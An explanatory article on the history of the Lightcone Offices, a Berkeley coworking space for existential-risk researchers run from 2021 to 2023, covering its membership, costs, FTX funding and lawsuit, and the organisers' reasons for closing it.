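# The Lightcone Offices in Berkeley and why they closed in 2023

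## What were the Lightcone Offices, and why were they built?

The Lightcone Offices were a free coworking space in Berkeley, California, for people working on existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential) and related causes. Lightcone Infrastructure, the Berkeley organisation that runs the web forum LessWrong, opened them in August 2021 on a floor of a downtown WeWork building and closed them on 24 March 2023. Oliver Habryka headed the organisation, and Ben Pace, a member of the small "campus team" that ran the space, told members that it would close. That March, Habryka and Pace published their internal messages about the decision as *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023). Much of the public record consists of that post and interviews with Habryka.

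The members came from several movements that share people and money. The rationalist community formed around LessWrong and a handful of related blogs, and focuses on clear reasoning and the risks of AI. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many effective altruists accept longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is a leading moral priority, which can easily lead to worrying about extinction. AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

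Habryka and Pace call the overlapping set of organisations, funders and people "the ecosystem". In *Filan Cabinet Podcast with Oliver Habryka* (2023), Habryka told the host, Daniel Filan, that people in it argue about labels but belong to one social network. He said that people who do this work tend to have friends, housemates or partners who do it too, and to live on money from one of the same few funders. The largest funder was the foundation Open Philanthropy. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX became another in 2022, through its Future Fund, until it collapsed that November. A jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud.

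### From a website to an office

Lightcone began as the team behind LessWrong, a web forum that grew out of essays on reasoning and AI. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started posting these essays around 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. By the mid-2010s Yudkowsky had stepped back and the forum was in decline. It ran on an old copy of Reddit's code with almost no tools for moderators, and one aggrieved user was creating hundreds of fake accounts a day to downvote people he disliked.

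Habryka, who had just left a job at the Centre for Effective Altruism, took the site over in 2017. He was still finishing a computer science degree and, as he told McKenzie in *Bits and bricks* (2025), was not a very good programmer, but he wrote new software for the forum anyway. Writers had told him they would not put work into a forum they did not expect to last, so he promised its core contributors that he would keep it going for five years. The new version went live late in 2017, and according to the EA Forum's article on the site, activity recovered and then held steady.

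The team regularly interviewed LessWrong's main contributors about what to improve, and by about 2020 their answers had shifted away from the website. Researchers said that LessWrong could help them find better collaborators or people to share an office with. Habryka recalls that some wanted co-founders and some wanted a place to engage with an idea in depth. He had revived the forum to support intellectual progress on AI and rationality. If a shortage of colleagues was now holding that progress back, more web development would not solve the problem.

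Habryka also helped to choose grants at the Long-Term Future Fund, where he saw how independent alignment researchers lived. He told Filan that their job was miserable because they had huge responsibility, no settled methods, and almost no mentors, and spent most of the day alone at home. He guessed that 60 to 70 percent of them became seriously anxious or depressed, and that many gave up within a year. He cited no survey for the percentage, but scaled it up from a rough figure for doctoral students. Even if that estimate is wrong, people who work alone get little feedback, and giving them desks among peers is a fairly direct remedy.

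The pandemic added two further considerations, one of which was how the community could act in a crisis. Habryka thought LessWrong had served its readers well in 2020, when they used it to work out how dangerous Covid was and how it would develop, but he could think of no change to the site that would have let them act together. They might have rented neighbouring houses and run their own testing. He believed they could even have made enough mRNA vaccine for a few hundred people, months before regulators approved any. He estimated that if artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) was 20 years away, five to ten of those years would be at least as crazy as 2020. He wanted a community that could stay together through such years and act early. The case for an office does not need this larger aim, but it helps explain why the team was soon thinking about a campus.

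The second consideration was timing. Many people had left the Bay Area during the lockdowns because there was little point in paying $3,500 a month for a studio flat when they could not go anywhere. Habryka saw their return as a rare chance to plan, almost from scratch, where this community would work and meet.

### The summit of 2021 and the choice of Berkeley

As soon as it could after the lockdowns, the team held a retreat called the Sanity and Survival Summit at a ranch in the wider Bay Area. Habryka later said about 80 people attended. In his announcement that October, he mentioned a five-day retreat for 60 to 70 people, almost certainly the same event. The team invited people who it thought lived up to the ideals of Yudkowsky's essays and had a decent chance of mattering to humanity's future. The sessions had no lectures. Anyone who wanted to lead a session first had to write a memo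 of at least two pages, which participants read in silence for ten minutes before questioning its author. The organisers tried to keep each group to nine or ten people.

At the last session, Habryka asked everyone whether Lightcone should build a campus. By his recollection, 75 to 80 percent of those present said they would very seriously consider changing where they lived if one existed. He recognized that this evidence was weak. His guests had just spent a year and a half largely alone, and he was asking them at the end of several good days together. They were also a hand-picked group, and saying they would consider a move didn't commit them to one. The answer justified trying something small and cheap before anything permanent, which is roughly what the team did.

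The team took longer to settle on a location. Attendees were considering New York and other cities. The team drafted a mock press release and a Q&A for a campus in the Presidio, the federal parkland at the northern end of San Francisco. Habryka's favourite was Treasure Island, in the middle of the bay, because some of the people he wanted preferred San Francisco and others the Berkeley side. He eventually concluded that only Berkeley would work, because most of the people the team most wanted to work with were already there or nearby, with jobs and families that made them hard to move. Habryka also argued to Filan that when a community depends on a shared pool of funds, everybody wants to be close to where the funding decisions are made, for fear of losing out, and for this community that was largely Berkeley.

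One reader who commented on the October announcement objected to the concentration of jobs in the Bay Area. The reader had a friend who hesitated to leave finance for AI safety because any employer would make him move there. The reader complained that Bay Area organisations all competed for the same few people, while New York, Austin, Seattle and London were full of qualified people with nowhere to apply. A member of the Lightcone team replied that he would love to build in other cities too, but that an office needs organisations to fill it, and the Bay Area already had several. That is a fair reason to start there, but it also means that the first office would go where the community was already most concentrated.

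Another commenter questioned whether sharing a building helps at all. He had advised dozens of organisations as a strategy consultant and had noticed no correlation between a team's office arrangements and its effectiveness. His evidence, which he called anecdotal, comes from organisations whose staff have colleagues whether or not they see them in person, while Lightcone's argument was strongest for researchers who had no colleagues.

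### The new name and the theory behind the offices

Habryka announced the change of direction on 1 October 2021, according to *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2021), LessWrong's index page of posts about the organisation. His announcement, *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!* (2021), explains that the old name had become confusing. "LessWrong" could mean the website, the organisation or the team within the organisation that ran the website, and he once used it in all three senses in one sentence at a meeting. The new name comes from physics, where an event's future light cone is the region of space and time that a signal from it could reach. Habryka liked it as a picture of how much of the universe humanity might one day fill with flourishing life. He then gave the new office the same name, and within months people could not tell whether "Lightcone" meant the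 organisation or the office.

By that October the team was working on much more than its forum. It had written software that helped the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund distribute more than $30 million in grants, and had helped to build the EA Forum and organise hundreds of local meetups. The announcement split the staff into a website team and a campus team for physical spaces. It also advertised a job on the campus team for a generalist who would help to build "a thriving in-person rationality and longtermism community in the Bay Area".

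The team had large ambitions when it had only just opened its first office. In a recruiting pitch, Habryka invited anyone who wanted to build a campus of 1,000 people to get in touch. The team member who had answered the complaint about other cities told a reader in the comments that success within five to ten years would include a hub of perhaps 500 people in the Bay Area, with growing hubs of 50 to 200 elsewhere. Neither figure came with a budget or a schedule.

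In a reply under the announcement, the writer, evidently Habryka, named three abilities he thought humanity would need to survive the arrival of advanced AI. People would have to do very good research, react fast in a crisis, and negotiate when the stakes were enormous. He had once hoped that the online side of the community would be enough to bring much of this about, but he now thought that a campus where people could talk face to face and at length was a big missing piece. Filan later asked him whether the in-person work was mainly about rationality or existential risk, and Habryka answered that it was definitely existential risk.

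He stated the theory behind the offices most plainly when he was about to abandon it, in a message that Pace passed on to members in January 2023. He wrote that the offices' value had depended substantially on the ecosystem being "roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems". If it was, then supporting the existing ecosystem and fixing its faults was one of the best things anyone could do. The gains from making hundreds of other people somewhat more productive would add up, so Lightcone would not need to solve alignment itself or pick out the one researcher who would.

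The reasoning assumed that an office would help these people get more done and that the world is better off when they do. The team had much better evidence for the first premise than for the second. The interviews, the lonely grantees and the vote at the summit all bear only on the first. In 2021 Habryka largely took the second as given. He credited the community in his announcement with an enormous amount of achievement, although he also wrote that he wanted to make sure it was steering humanity towards safer futures. The second premise matters because an office that speeds up harmful work does harm, however well the staff run it.

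### When the offices opened and closed

The Lightcone Offices opened in August 2021, a date Habryka and Pace give twice in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. Their remark in March 2023 that the project had run for a year and a half fits that date, and Habryka's announcement of 1 October 2021 lists the office among the things the team had already done. In *Lightcone Infrastructure/LessWrong is looking for funding*, Habryka told potential donors in June 2023 that Lightcone had run the offices "during 2022 and early 2023", but this was probably just a loose summary of recent work.

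The team could open so early because it treated the offices as a prototype. Pace and Habryka wanted to learn whether people would come, so they rented from WeWork on short terms instead of negotiating a one- or two-year lease, and had the space running in three weeks.

- **August 2021:** The offices open in downtown Berkeley.
- **1 October 2021:** Habryka announces that the LessWrong team is now Lightcone Infrastructure.
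- **October 2022:** Habryka writes down a long list of doubts about the ecosystem.
- **8 November 2022:** Lightcone signs the agreement to buy the Rose Garden Inn, a Berkeley hotel to which it plans to move the offices. FTX collapses the same week.
- **26 January 2023:** Pace tells members on the office's Slack channel that the offices will close.
- **14 March 2023:** Habryka and Pace publish the messages on LessWrong.
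- **24 March 2023:** The offices open for the last time, with a goodbye party.

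## Who worked there, how did people get in, and what did it cost?

Three organisations had their main office in the space when Pace announced that it would close. FAR, now FAR.AI, is a non-profit that researches ways to make AI systems safe and supports outside researchers. AI Impacts studies how AI is likely to develop and what effects it may have, partly by surveying AI researchers. Encultured was a start-up that wanted to build a video game in which researchers could run safety experiments on AI systems.

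Many other members worked alone or in small groups. John Wentworth, an independent researcher on the mathematical foundations of alignment, held sessions there called Framing Practica, and Alex Mennen ran a series of maths talks. Several people worked in teams on shard theory, the hypothesis that training gives a mind many separate values that become active in different situations, rather than one overall goal.

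SERI MATS, the training programme for new alignment researchers, also brought many participants to the offices for about two and a half months. They attended talks and workshops and did research under a mentor, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* (2022), which describes a grant for a cohort that had started in Berkeley to continue in London. Summer 2022 was probably busy, since many longtermist programmes in Berkeley drew people from all over that summer, according to *An EA's Guide to Berkeley and the Bay Area*. Lightcone did not charge SERI MATS for the space, as Habryka mentioned in a later appeal for donations, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*.

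Habryka estimated in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* that a total of 500 to 600 people used the offices. He started from a chart of how many different people used a keycard each week in 2022, excluding the first three weeks. Members could bring guests, who had no keycards, and he thought they made the true number 30 to 50 percent higher. He estimated that the chart left out 200 to 300 people, including guests, partygoers and those who came only in 2021 or early 2023. That implies that about 300 people used a keycard in 2022. The weekly count is a poor guide to how full the rooms were because it counts someone who came once the same as someone who came every day.

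Habryka later recalled that more than 100 people had roughly permanent access. If both estimates are right, about one in five or six of the people who ever used the offices had such access.

### How the offices ran

Lightcone gave its members food and drink as well as desks. WeWork, which rents out ready-made offices, charged between $1,000 and $6,000 a month for each room, depending on the number of desks. When Pace announced the closure, he offered to introduce members to his contact at WeWork so they could pay for their rooms themselves. Lightcone bought much of the furniture. Habryka's rough count was 40 standing desks, 40 office chairs and 20 couches. The number of couches fits the team's aim of getting people to talk to each other.

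Lightcone also leased at least two properties that it called Lighthouses. Pace told members in January 2023 that the first had closed and the second would stay open for a few more months. He did not describe the properties. They may have been shared houses for members or visitors, but this is a guess based on the name and the separate leases.

### Admission

Pace did much of the screening. For each applicant, he read some of their public writing and contacted a couple of references he trusted. Many of the references gave surprisingly honest answers.

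*Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* explains how the team decided whom to invite. It let in people whose work on existential risk it respected or was excited about, as well as people and organisations in good standing in the EA and longtermist world, along with their staff and associates. Signs of good standing included widely read research, a record of getting a lot done, and major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX. The team kept out people it thought had violated important norms, for example by lying or committing sexual assault, and people it thought would repel many others, because they lacked basic social skills or because many people found them scary.

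Pace admitted that good standing had dominated his choices for the previous 12 months, although he had come to doubt that it was good evidence of people's motives or ability. Another weakness was that a large grant counted as a sign of standing. Open Philanthropy and FTX also paid for much of Lightcone's work, so their decisions affected both whether the office could exist and who worked there, even though neither funder chose the members. Checking whether an applicant has a large grant is also much quicker than judging whether their research is any good, which may partly explain why standing came to matter so much.

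The rule about norms was hard to apply when the evidence was second-hand. In early 2023, two people asked to visit for a week. Their listed references were positive, but someone else told Pace that former employees felt the pair had taken advantage of them and were afraid to come forward. Pace thought that if vague, anonymous reports were enough to ban someone, people could easily abuse the system. He accepted the visit and told one of the applicants that the report weighed on his mind. On the first day, another person in the office privately raised similar concerns with him. His policy protected applicants from rumours, but it also meant he didn't look into the complaint properly until after the visitors had arrived.

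In his list of doubts from October 2022, Habryka wrote that he had felt strong social pressure to exclude "interesting but socially slightly awkward people", and that giving in to it was probably a terrible mistake. Few people would object to excluding someone whom many members find frightening. Slight awkwardness is a much weaker reason, and excluding people for it may well keep out those with unusual ideas about AI.

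Habryka also worried that the offices had entrenched a social hierarchy that had little to do with anything he cared about. Lightcone and Constellation, another shared workspace for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, had appeared when much more money and status were available, and he thought the inner circles of the Bay Area community had become a lot worse as a result. Although he had founded one of the two offices, he still worried that some important group would leave him out.

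Pace thought he had admitted too many well-connected people, and Habryka thought he had turned away too many odd ones. Both errors would leave an office with more people who already fit in. Neither said how many people applied or how many the team refused, so it is hard to tell how much difference the policy made.

### The cost

In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka gave the running costs as monthly figures, except for Lightcone's own staff time, which he guessed was worth $75,000 a year. The running costs come to about $2.1 million over 18 months.

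| Item | Per month | Over 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $70,000 | $1,260,000 |
| Food and drink | $35,000 | $630,000 |
| Contractors | $5,000 | $90,000 |
| Lightcone staff time | $6,250 | $112,500 |
| Total | $116,250 | $2,092,500 |

A commenter on the EA Forum worked out the same 18-month total but gave the monthly cost as $185,000, because they had added a year of staff time to one month of the other costs.

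Habryka replied that the true total was closer to $3 million. For five or six months Lightcone had rented two floors, which brought the rent to about $140,000 a month, and it had also spent more on food. He had also left out the furniture, which he guessed had cost $136,000. The second floor adds $350,000 to $420,000 in rent and, if the food bill also doubled, $175,000 to $210,000 in food. With the furniture, the total is between $2.75 million and $2.86 million. The offices were also open for a month or two longer than 18 months, which is enough to bring the total to about $3 million.

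Habryka later told potential donors that the offices and the Lighthouses together had cost $2.25 million in one year. That figure also fits the higher estimate better, although it doesn't separate the offices from the Lighthouses. At $3 million, the offices cost roughly $1,600 a month for each of the 100 or so people with permanent access, though part of that money paid for visitors' desks and meals.

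Habryka thought the rent was about 1.5 times what it needed to be, partly because the team had started quickly with WeWork. The team then spent about a year working out where to move long term, and for much of that time it wanted to be able to leave within two months. If he was right, an ordinary lease on one floor would have cost about $47,000 a month, and Lightcone paid about $420,000 extra over 18 months.

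Still, the flexibility was worth something. A 24-month lease from August 2021 would have run until the summer of 2023, several months after Lightcone wanted to leave. Unless it found another tenant, Lightcone would have paid about $1.12 million over the full lease, only $140,000 less than WeWork charged for one floor over 18 months. The short terms look more wasteful if one assumes, as the team did for most of that time, that the offices would last.

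### The funders

Lightcone's three big funders in these years were Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn.

Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $4.5 million over two years. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* gives the offices and LessWrong as two examples of Lightcone's work. The support dates from September 2022, according to *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023), four months before Pace told members that the offices would close. Because the money was for general support, Lightcone could decide how to divide it, and the grant does not show how much went to the offices.

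Habryka wrote on the EA Forum in 2024 that FTX had given Lightcone about $4 million in grants, all in 2022. By the time FTX collapsed, Lightcone had spent almost all of it, mostly on the offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a related site for technical research.

The Rose Garden Inn had separate funding. Lightcone bought the hotel for $16.5 million with a loan from Tallinn. Habryka wrote in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* that FTX never gave money directly for the project but encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively. FTX did cover a $1 million deposit during the purchase, and that deposit later became part of a lawsuit.

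### The FTX estate's claim

A bankrupt company's estate collects its remaining assets to repay the people it owes. Under US law, the estate can also sue to recover gifts the company made shortly before it failed, even if the recipient knew nothing about any fraud. FTX's estate filed such a case in the Delaware bankruptcy court on 13 May 2024, according to the docket in PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). The lead defendant was the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that acted as Lightcone's legal parent and received grants on its behalf. The estate also sued both the FTX Foundation and the company that owned the hotel, as well as Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc., a separate corporation that Habryka had set up for future projects. He said the most it had ever done was receive $50 from him in its bank account.

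The FTX estate wanted about $5 million. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* (2024) lists a $2 million grant in March 2022 and 14 later transfers totalling $2.9 million, and treats the hotel deposit as a further $1 million. Habryka counted about $4 million in grants and $1 million for the deposit. His total is close to the $4.9 million that Protos lists before adding the deposit, so Protos may have counted the deposit twice.

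Protos reported that FTX claimed its $5 million had helped to buy the hotel. Habryka said Lightcone had used no FTX funds in the purchase. He said the deposit had gone to an escrow company, which holds money until a sale goes through, and that Lightcone had never owned the deposit. The escrow company was due to return it in early November 2022, just as FTX was collapsing, but could not reach anyone at FTX. By his account, the dispute over the grants was mainly about money Lightcone had already spent on its offices and websites.

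Lightcone did not handle the early stages well. The estate complained that CFAR had ignored its letters for months in 2023, and Habryka agreed that this was true of some of them. He had spent months interviewing bankruptcy lawyers, and as far as he could remember, all of them had told him to wait before replying. He later thought this advice was "kind of a mistake". Lightcone eventually offered about $700,000 of its roughly $900,000 in assets and cash, and the estate rejected the offer without making a counteroffer.

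One commenter asked why Lightcone had not returned its FTX money, given how much Habryka had written about the harm connected with FTX. The commenter pointed out that Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity for several EA organisations, had paid the FTX estate as much as it had received from FTX in 2022. Habryka replied that Lightcone had spent or promised the money before the fraud became clear, and had no cash left by early 2023. Open Philanthropy had declined his request for money to repay FTX's creditors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing debts.

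Habryka also thought the law was unfair to charities. A 1998 act protects some donations from individuals, and he wanted Congress to extend it to donations from companies and foundations. Another commenter doubted this would have helped, because the act does not protect gifts from a donor who meant to defraud creditors. The commenter also argued that a charity has at least benefited from the money, while the victims have received nothing. That seems a strong reason for the estate to recover something, but it does not determine how much a charity should repay once it has spent a grant as the donor intended.

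By late 2024, Lightcone had settled the case for $1.7 million, according to Habryka's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. He described this as around half of what FTX had given, although it is closer to 43 percent of $4 million. Legal fees came to another 15 percent, or about $600,000. Tallinn and the parent organisation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund provided the $1.7 million, partly as an advance on later donations. Tallinn would give Lightcone only half of what the fund recommended until he had held back $1.29 million.

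## Why did Habryka and Pace come to doubt the community they served?

Habryka wrote down his doubts in October 2022, the month before FTX collapsed. He listed 17 points, nearly all about AI and the people who worked on its risks, and none mentioned FTX. He wrote that he had been feeling "a bunch of doom" and had lost his sense of direction for himself and for Lightcone.

The other messages date from 26 January 2023, when Pace told members that the offices would close. His announcement included a short statement of Habryka's reasons. A member then asked on Slack how running the space could do harm, and Habryka answered with a message about FTX and the AI companies, pasting the October list underneath. Pace then added his own reasons. Both men were writing quickly for people who knew them. Pace asked readers to forgive him for being imprecise, and Habryka said he did not feel confident about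 the details.

Pace first posted a bare announcement of the closure on LessWrong. He and Habryka published their reasons there about a month later, on 14 March, after a colleague prodded them. When a reader remarked that a startling claim was buried in a post about offices, a member of the team replied that they were still working through their thoughts and had no settled position.

The collapse of FTX strengthened a doubt that Habryka already had. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* he wrote that his trust in the ecosystem had fallen over the past year, and that the collapse had given this decline "a substantial boost". Still, in early November Lightcone signed for the hotel meant to house the offices, so the October doubts alone had not changed its plans.

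### Why doubt was enough

Habryka argued that the office helped its members do more of whatever they were already doing. Because Lightcone did little to choose between good and bad work, it was helping to "pretty indiscriminately grow and accelerate the things around us". He thought there was a real chance that those things were making the world worse, so he could not justify the effort and money. He did not claim to know that the ecosystem did more harm than good, and he thought that in many possible futures, maybe most, he would return to building it up.

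Habryka and Pace gave no numbers, but an invented example shows how doubt could be enough to justify closing the office. Suppose the ecosystem does 100 units of good if it is on track and 150 units of harm if it is not, and the office increases either effect by 2 percent. With a 10 percent chance of harm, the office is worth 0.02 × (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 150) = 1.5 units. With a 40 percent chance, it is worth nothing. If Lightcone could do 0.5 units of good with the same staff and money elsewhere, it should close the office once the chance of harm passes 30 percent. Above 40 percent, running the office better would make matters worse, because it would raise the 2 percent.

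Pace agreed with the decision, but he explained in the comments that he had wanted to move on mainly because the team could do something greater. Even in the last six months, when he expected to leave, he had thought the office worth paying for. Pace thought the office did some good on balance, but less than an alternative would, while Habryka was no longer sure that it did any.

A commenter who recruited people into AI safety in France objected to the word "indiscriminately", having assumed that Lightcone could keep out anyone whose judgement it distrusted. If Lightcone could pick members whose work was good, the commenter argued, the office's value would not depend on that of the whole ecosystem. Pace replied that the office existed to support the EA community, and that Lightcone did not get to decide alone who belonged to that community. He had asked himself what a good custodian of the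 community would do with the space, and had welcomed some people he was not excited about, such as the first effective altruist from some country, because they had few connections.

Pace compared himself to someone in the marketing department of a large company. The department may be pleasant and well run, but if the chief executive is stealing money, its staff are still helping him. He also described how the office might have contributed to another FTX. A clever, charismatic person with terrible ethics could gain good standing in EA, get a desk, hire capable people who expected to do good, and lead them into something corrupt. Pace thought he would have let Bankman-Fried into the office during the early days of Alameda, the trading firm Bankman-Fried founded before FTX.

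This explains why the office was so open, but not why it had to stay that way. Pace wrote that he wanted "a far more discerning boundary" around whatever he built next. Lightcone could have tightened admission instead of closing the office, although it would have had to turn away people it had promised to support.

### FTX and the habits behind it

Most people in EA could agree that FTX had done great harm. Habryka argued that although the scale of the harm was unusual, its causes were fairly typical of the ecosystem. He saw the same attitude to honesty throughout it, and the same readiness to pursue aggressive plans because their consequences looked good in a crude calculation.

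Part of Habryka's evidence came from his own time at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). In the podcast interview with Filan, he said that he had been depressed there for a year and a half, and that its culture now looked to him like a precursor of FTX. He said that people there lied a lot, and that the board and his colleagues were often surprisingly apathetic about it. One example he gave was CEA's merger with Giving What We Can, a group whose members pledge part of their income to charity. CEA announced and carried out the merger almost entirely in the week of a big conference. Habryka guessed that the leaders had chosen that week because anyone likely to object would be busy.

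Habryka was just as harsh about William MacAskill, the philosopher who helped to found EA and was CEA's chief executive at the time. He wrote on the EA Forum that he had seen about a dozen cases in eight years where MacAskill gave up some integrity, or some of the community's health, for popularity and prestige. A commenter who seemed to know MacAskill better replied that MacAskill found public life stressful and did it out of duty. Habryka deferred somewhat to the commenter on MacAskill's character but thought the motive mattered little, since people often chase prestige because they believe it will help their cause.

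After a long talk with MacAskill, Habryka withdrew some of this in a comment that he repeated under Filan's post about the interview. He now thought it was wrong to say that MacAskill had neglected his job, because MacAskill had been working on the merger, reorganising staff and raising money when he seemed absent. MacAskill had also set the merger date himself and was fairly confident that he had not chosen it for tactical reasons. Habryka stood by most of his other comments, but the correction weakens the comparison with FTX, because one of his more vivid examples of deception was probably an accident of scheduling.

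### Helping to start the AI race

Habryka's most serious charge was that people and ideas from alignment, EA and the rationalist community had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which he regarded as the leaders in building artificial general intelligence. He said he would feel better about a world where none of them existed, though he was quite uncertain. In October he had written that talk of AI risk seemed to make people want to race. He had also noticed that people who worried about AI were responsible for a large share of its progress. He considered another explanation, that the movement attracts clever people who are open to weird ideas and would have done well in AI anyway, but thought it less likely.

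Readers asked how much difference all this had made. One commenter recalled a conversation in which Habryka seemed to believe that the community had brought advanced AI forward by more than ten years. A reply, evidently from Habryka, gave that about a 3 percent chance, because hardware would have become cheap enough within a decade for someone else to try the same methods. Another commenter guessed five years. No one offered a calculation, but even a few years would matter to Habryka, who thought more time improved humanity's chances of survival.

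Another commenter accepted that the influence was massive but thought it was good. He had cut his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 80 percent to between 1 and 10 percent. He believed that companies could solve alignment by trial and error, and that the community deserved credit for getting them to care about it. If he was right about how hard alignment is, much of Habryka's case fails, because helping careful people build AI sooner would do little harm.

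Habryka was particularly worried about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Alignment researchers helped to develop it, partly as a step towards making AI do what people want. In October, Habryka objected that RLHF would make unsafe systems look safe, so people would stop taking the problem seriously. He also expected it to lead to products that would attract large investments in AI. By January he guessed that it had already greatly increased investment and might have set off an arms race between Microsoft and Google. RLHF did make chatbots much easier to sell, but it is hard to know how long companies would have taken to find it, or something like it, without the alignment researchers.

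*What just happened?*, a later essay on the history of the field, also argues that a "pragmatic" style of alignment research helped the three companies push towards general AI in the name of safety, and that the distinction between safety and capabilities research lost most of its meaning. Habryka had complained of the same thing in October. He suspected that researchers blurred the distinction because they got more credit for describing their work as both, especially from effective altruists.

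Anthropic was the hardest case, because its founders shared many of the community's fears. Habryka understood the company's plan as doing a lot of capabilities work to gain influence, then behaving more carefully than its rivals when AI became dangerous. He did not think the plan was doomed, but it relied on trusting the company's leaders, and he could judge their character only slightly better than he had judged that of FTX's leaders. Pace added that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had barely explained his views on alignment while receiving far more money and staff than the thinkers everyone argued about. Pace thought Amodei looked disastrously optimistic from a distance.

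### Research for the sake of appearances

Habryka also wrote that a "really substantial fraction" of people in alignment research were mainly trying to make the field look legitimate. He thought good researchers could tell and felt deceived, and that these efforts also led people to argue about how work would look instead of whether it was true or useful.

A commenter named Thomas thought this was wrong about most of the field. He sorted the research groups he knew and guessed that 10 to 20 percent fitted the description. Habryka replied that he would put all of DeepMind's safety work in that group, though he thought its researchers meant well. Rohin Shah, who worked on alignment at DeepMind, agreed that a fair part of the work there, especially his own, aimed to make the problem look serious to others, and he defended that as worth doing. But he called it "pretty wild" to include everything,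 and listed projects on supervising AI systems and understanding how they work internally as counterexamples. Habryka said he had got the idea from Shah himself, and remembered him saying that nearly all the work was about convincing colleagues that the problem was real. Shah was surprised and tried to work out which of his remarks could have led to the misunderstanding.

Another reader suggested that Thomas and Habryka were counting different people. The share would be much higher if "the field" included everyone who had ever received a grant for AI safety, or the Anthropic staff who worked on capabilities. Habryka's phrase could also cover both showing sceptical colleagues a real danger and polishing the field's image. Shah's account gives some support to the claim that persuasion was a common motive at DeepMind, but much less to the claim that it was dishonest.

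### Reputation, careers and alienation

Habryka had seen the concern for appearances first-hand as head of LessWrong. Several influential people had recently asked him to delete posts and comments or threaten their authors with moderation. The subjects included OpenAI's lack of seriousness about alignment, ways of making people more intelligent, and gene drives against malaria, which spread an engineered gene through wild mosquitoes. None of the people who complained had first posted a reply arguing for their own view. Habryka thought people would have discussed all of these subjects freely on the site seven years earlier. He partly blamed himself, because he had made LessWrong look more respectable, which may have made it less tolerant of odd ideas.

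He also knew researchers who said they thought more clearly after leaving Berkeley, but he admitted he did not know whether their work had improved. When asked why, he pointed to a status hierarchy in the Bay Area that was strong but hard to read, and that made people feel they had to adopt certain views to get by. He thought this pressure had grown since FTX collapsed because less money was available.

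Pace's complaints were mostly about motives. He wrote that more of the newcomers wanted an interesting, well-paid job among nice nerds, or had noticed that funders were handing out a lot of money on trust. One member told him that they often could not tell whether a newcomer asking about research was curious or trying to learn how to get rewarded, because the questions sounded the same. Someone else had come to the office looking for "the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano", both leading alignment researchers. When Pace asked which of Yudkowsky's qualities they wanted, they admitted that they knew little about him and were repeating a colleague's phrase.

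Pace saw the same change in writing on the EA Forum, where he thought people increasingly used words to show which side they were on rather than to explain how the world works. He was irritated by how easily effective altruists called a person or project "high impact". He believed that many of them, if they thought about it, would find they did not know whether the impact was good or bad. These are anecdotes from someone already inclined to leave. But his interviews with members that January made him more hopeful. He spoke to the heads of the three resident organisations and 13 other people, for about 45 minutes each, and learned of good effects he had not known about.

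Habryka suspected that much of his gloom came from seeing his social world become more professional and lose the things he had liked about it. He wrote that people in that position often cling to an outdated way of life and invent "fancy rationalizations" for preferring it. He also felt threatened as the field came to demand advanced skill in machine learning. This is a good reason to give his impressions of the community's mood less weight than the parts of his case that others can check, though it doesn't make his claims about AI false.

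A former Oxford philosopher made a related charge on the EA Forum. Pace had named FTX, OpenAI, Anthropic, CEA and MacAskill's public career as projects that did not reflect the values he cared about. He contrasted them with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped to found, and CFAR, all of which had closed or lacked support. The philosopher replied that CEA and MacAskill had helped to save many lives through global health charities. He added that if public worry about AI had sped up its development, the groups Pace admired deserved much of the blame, and MacAskill had done harm only to the extent that he spread their ideas. This is a strong reply to Pace's contrast but a weaker one to Habryka's argument, because Habryka had named the rationalist community among those who helped to start the AI companies and counted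 his own work on LessWrong among the things he might regret.

### The dialogue with kave

Habryka restated the argument most clearly that September in *Navigating an ecosystem that might or might not be bad for the world* (2023), a written conversation with a friend who goes by kave. He felt as if he worked for a company with a gullible chief executive, where others might use anything he built for bad ends. If the ecosystem was bad and most of his effect on the world came through it, he argued, his work had negative expected value and he "should just go home or something".

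Kave had expected a different conclusion, that if the ecosystem does harm, someone with influence over it might do the most good by fixing it. Habryka answered that he expected to add a lot to the movement's power but was much less confident that he could steer it. He also needed the movement's money and people to keep going.

Kave then challenged the claim that Lightcone helped people indiscriminately, pointing out that Habryka chose which posts to promote on LessWrong, set its rules, recruited writers and shaped discussion through the site's design. Kave argued that an ecosystem consists of what its members do, and that building something good has large direct effects. Habryka accepted that he had this control over LessWrong but doubted it would stop the site from supplying talent to AI companies, or would have helped anyone notice FTX's fraud sooner. Kave thought Habryka should worry about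 the supply of talent but should not reject a plan just because it left other problems unsolved.

Kave's reply applies better to a website than to the offices, because a forum can reward careful arguments regardless of who wrote them, while free office space helps people with whatever they do next. Habryka partly came round to this view, agreeing that clearer explanations of the risks from AI, and easily checked facts about alignment research, would be hard for anyone to misuse.

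### What Habryka has said since

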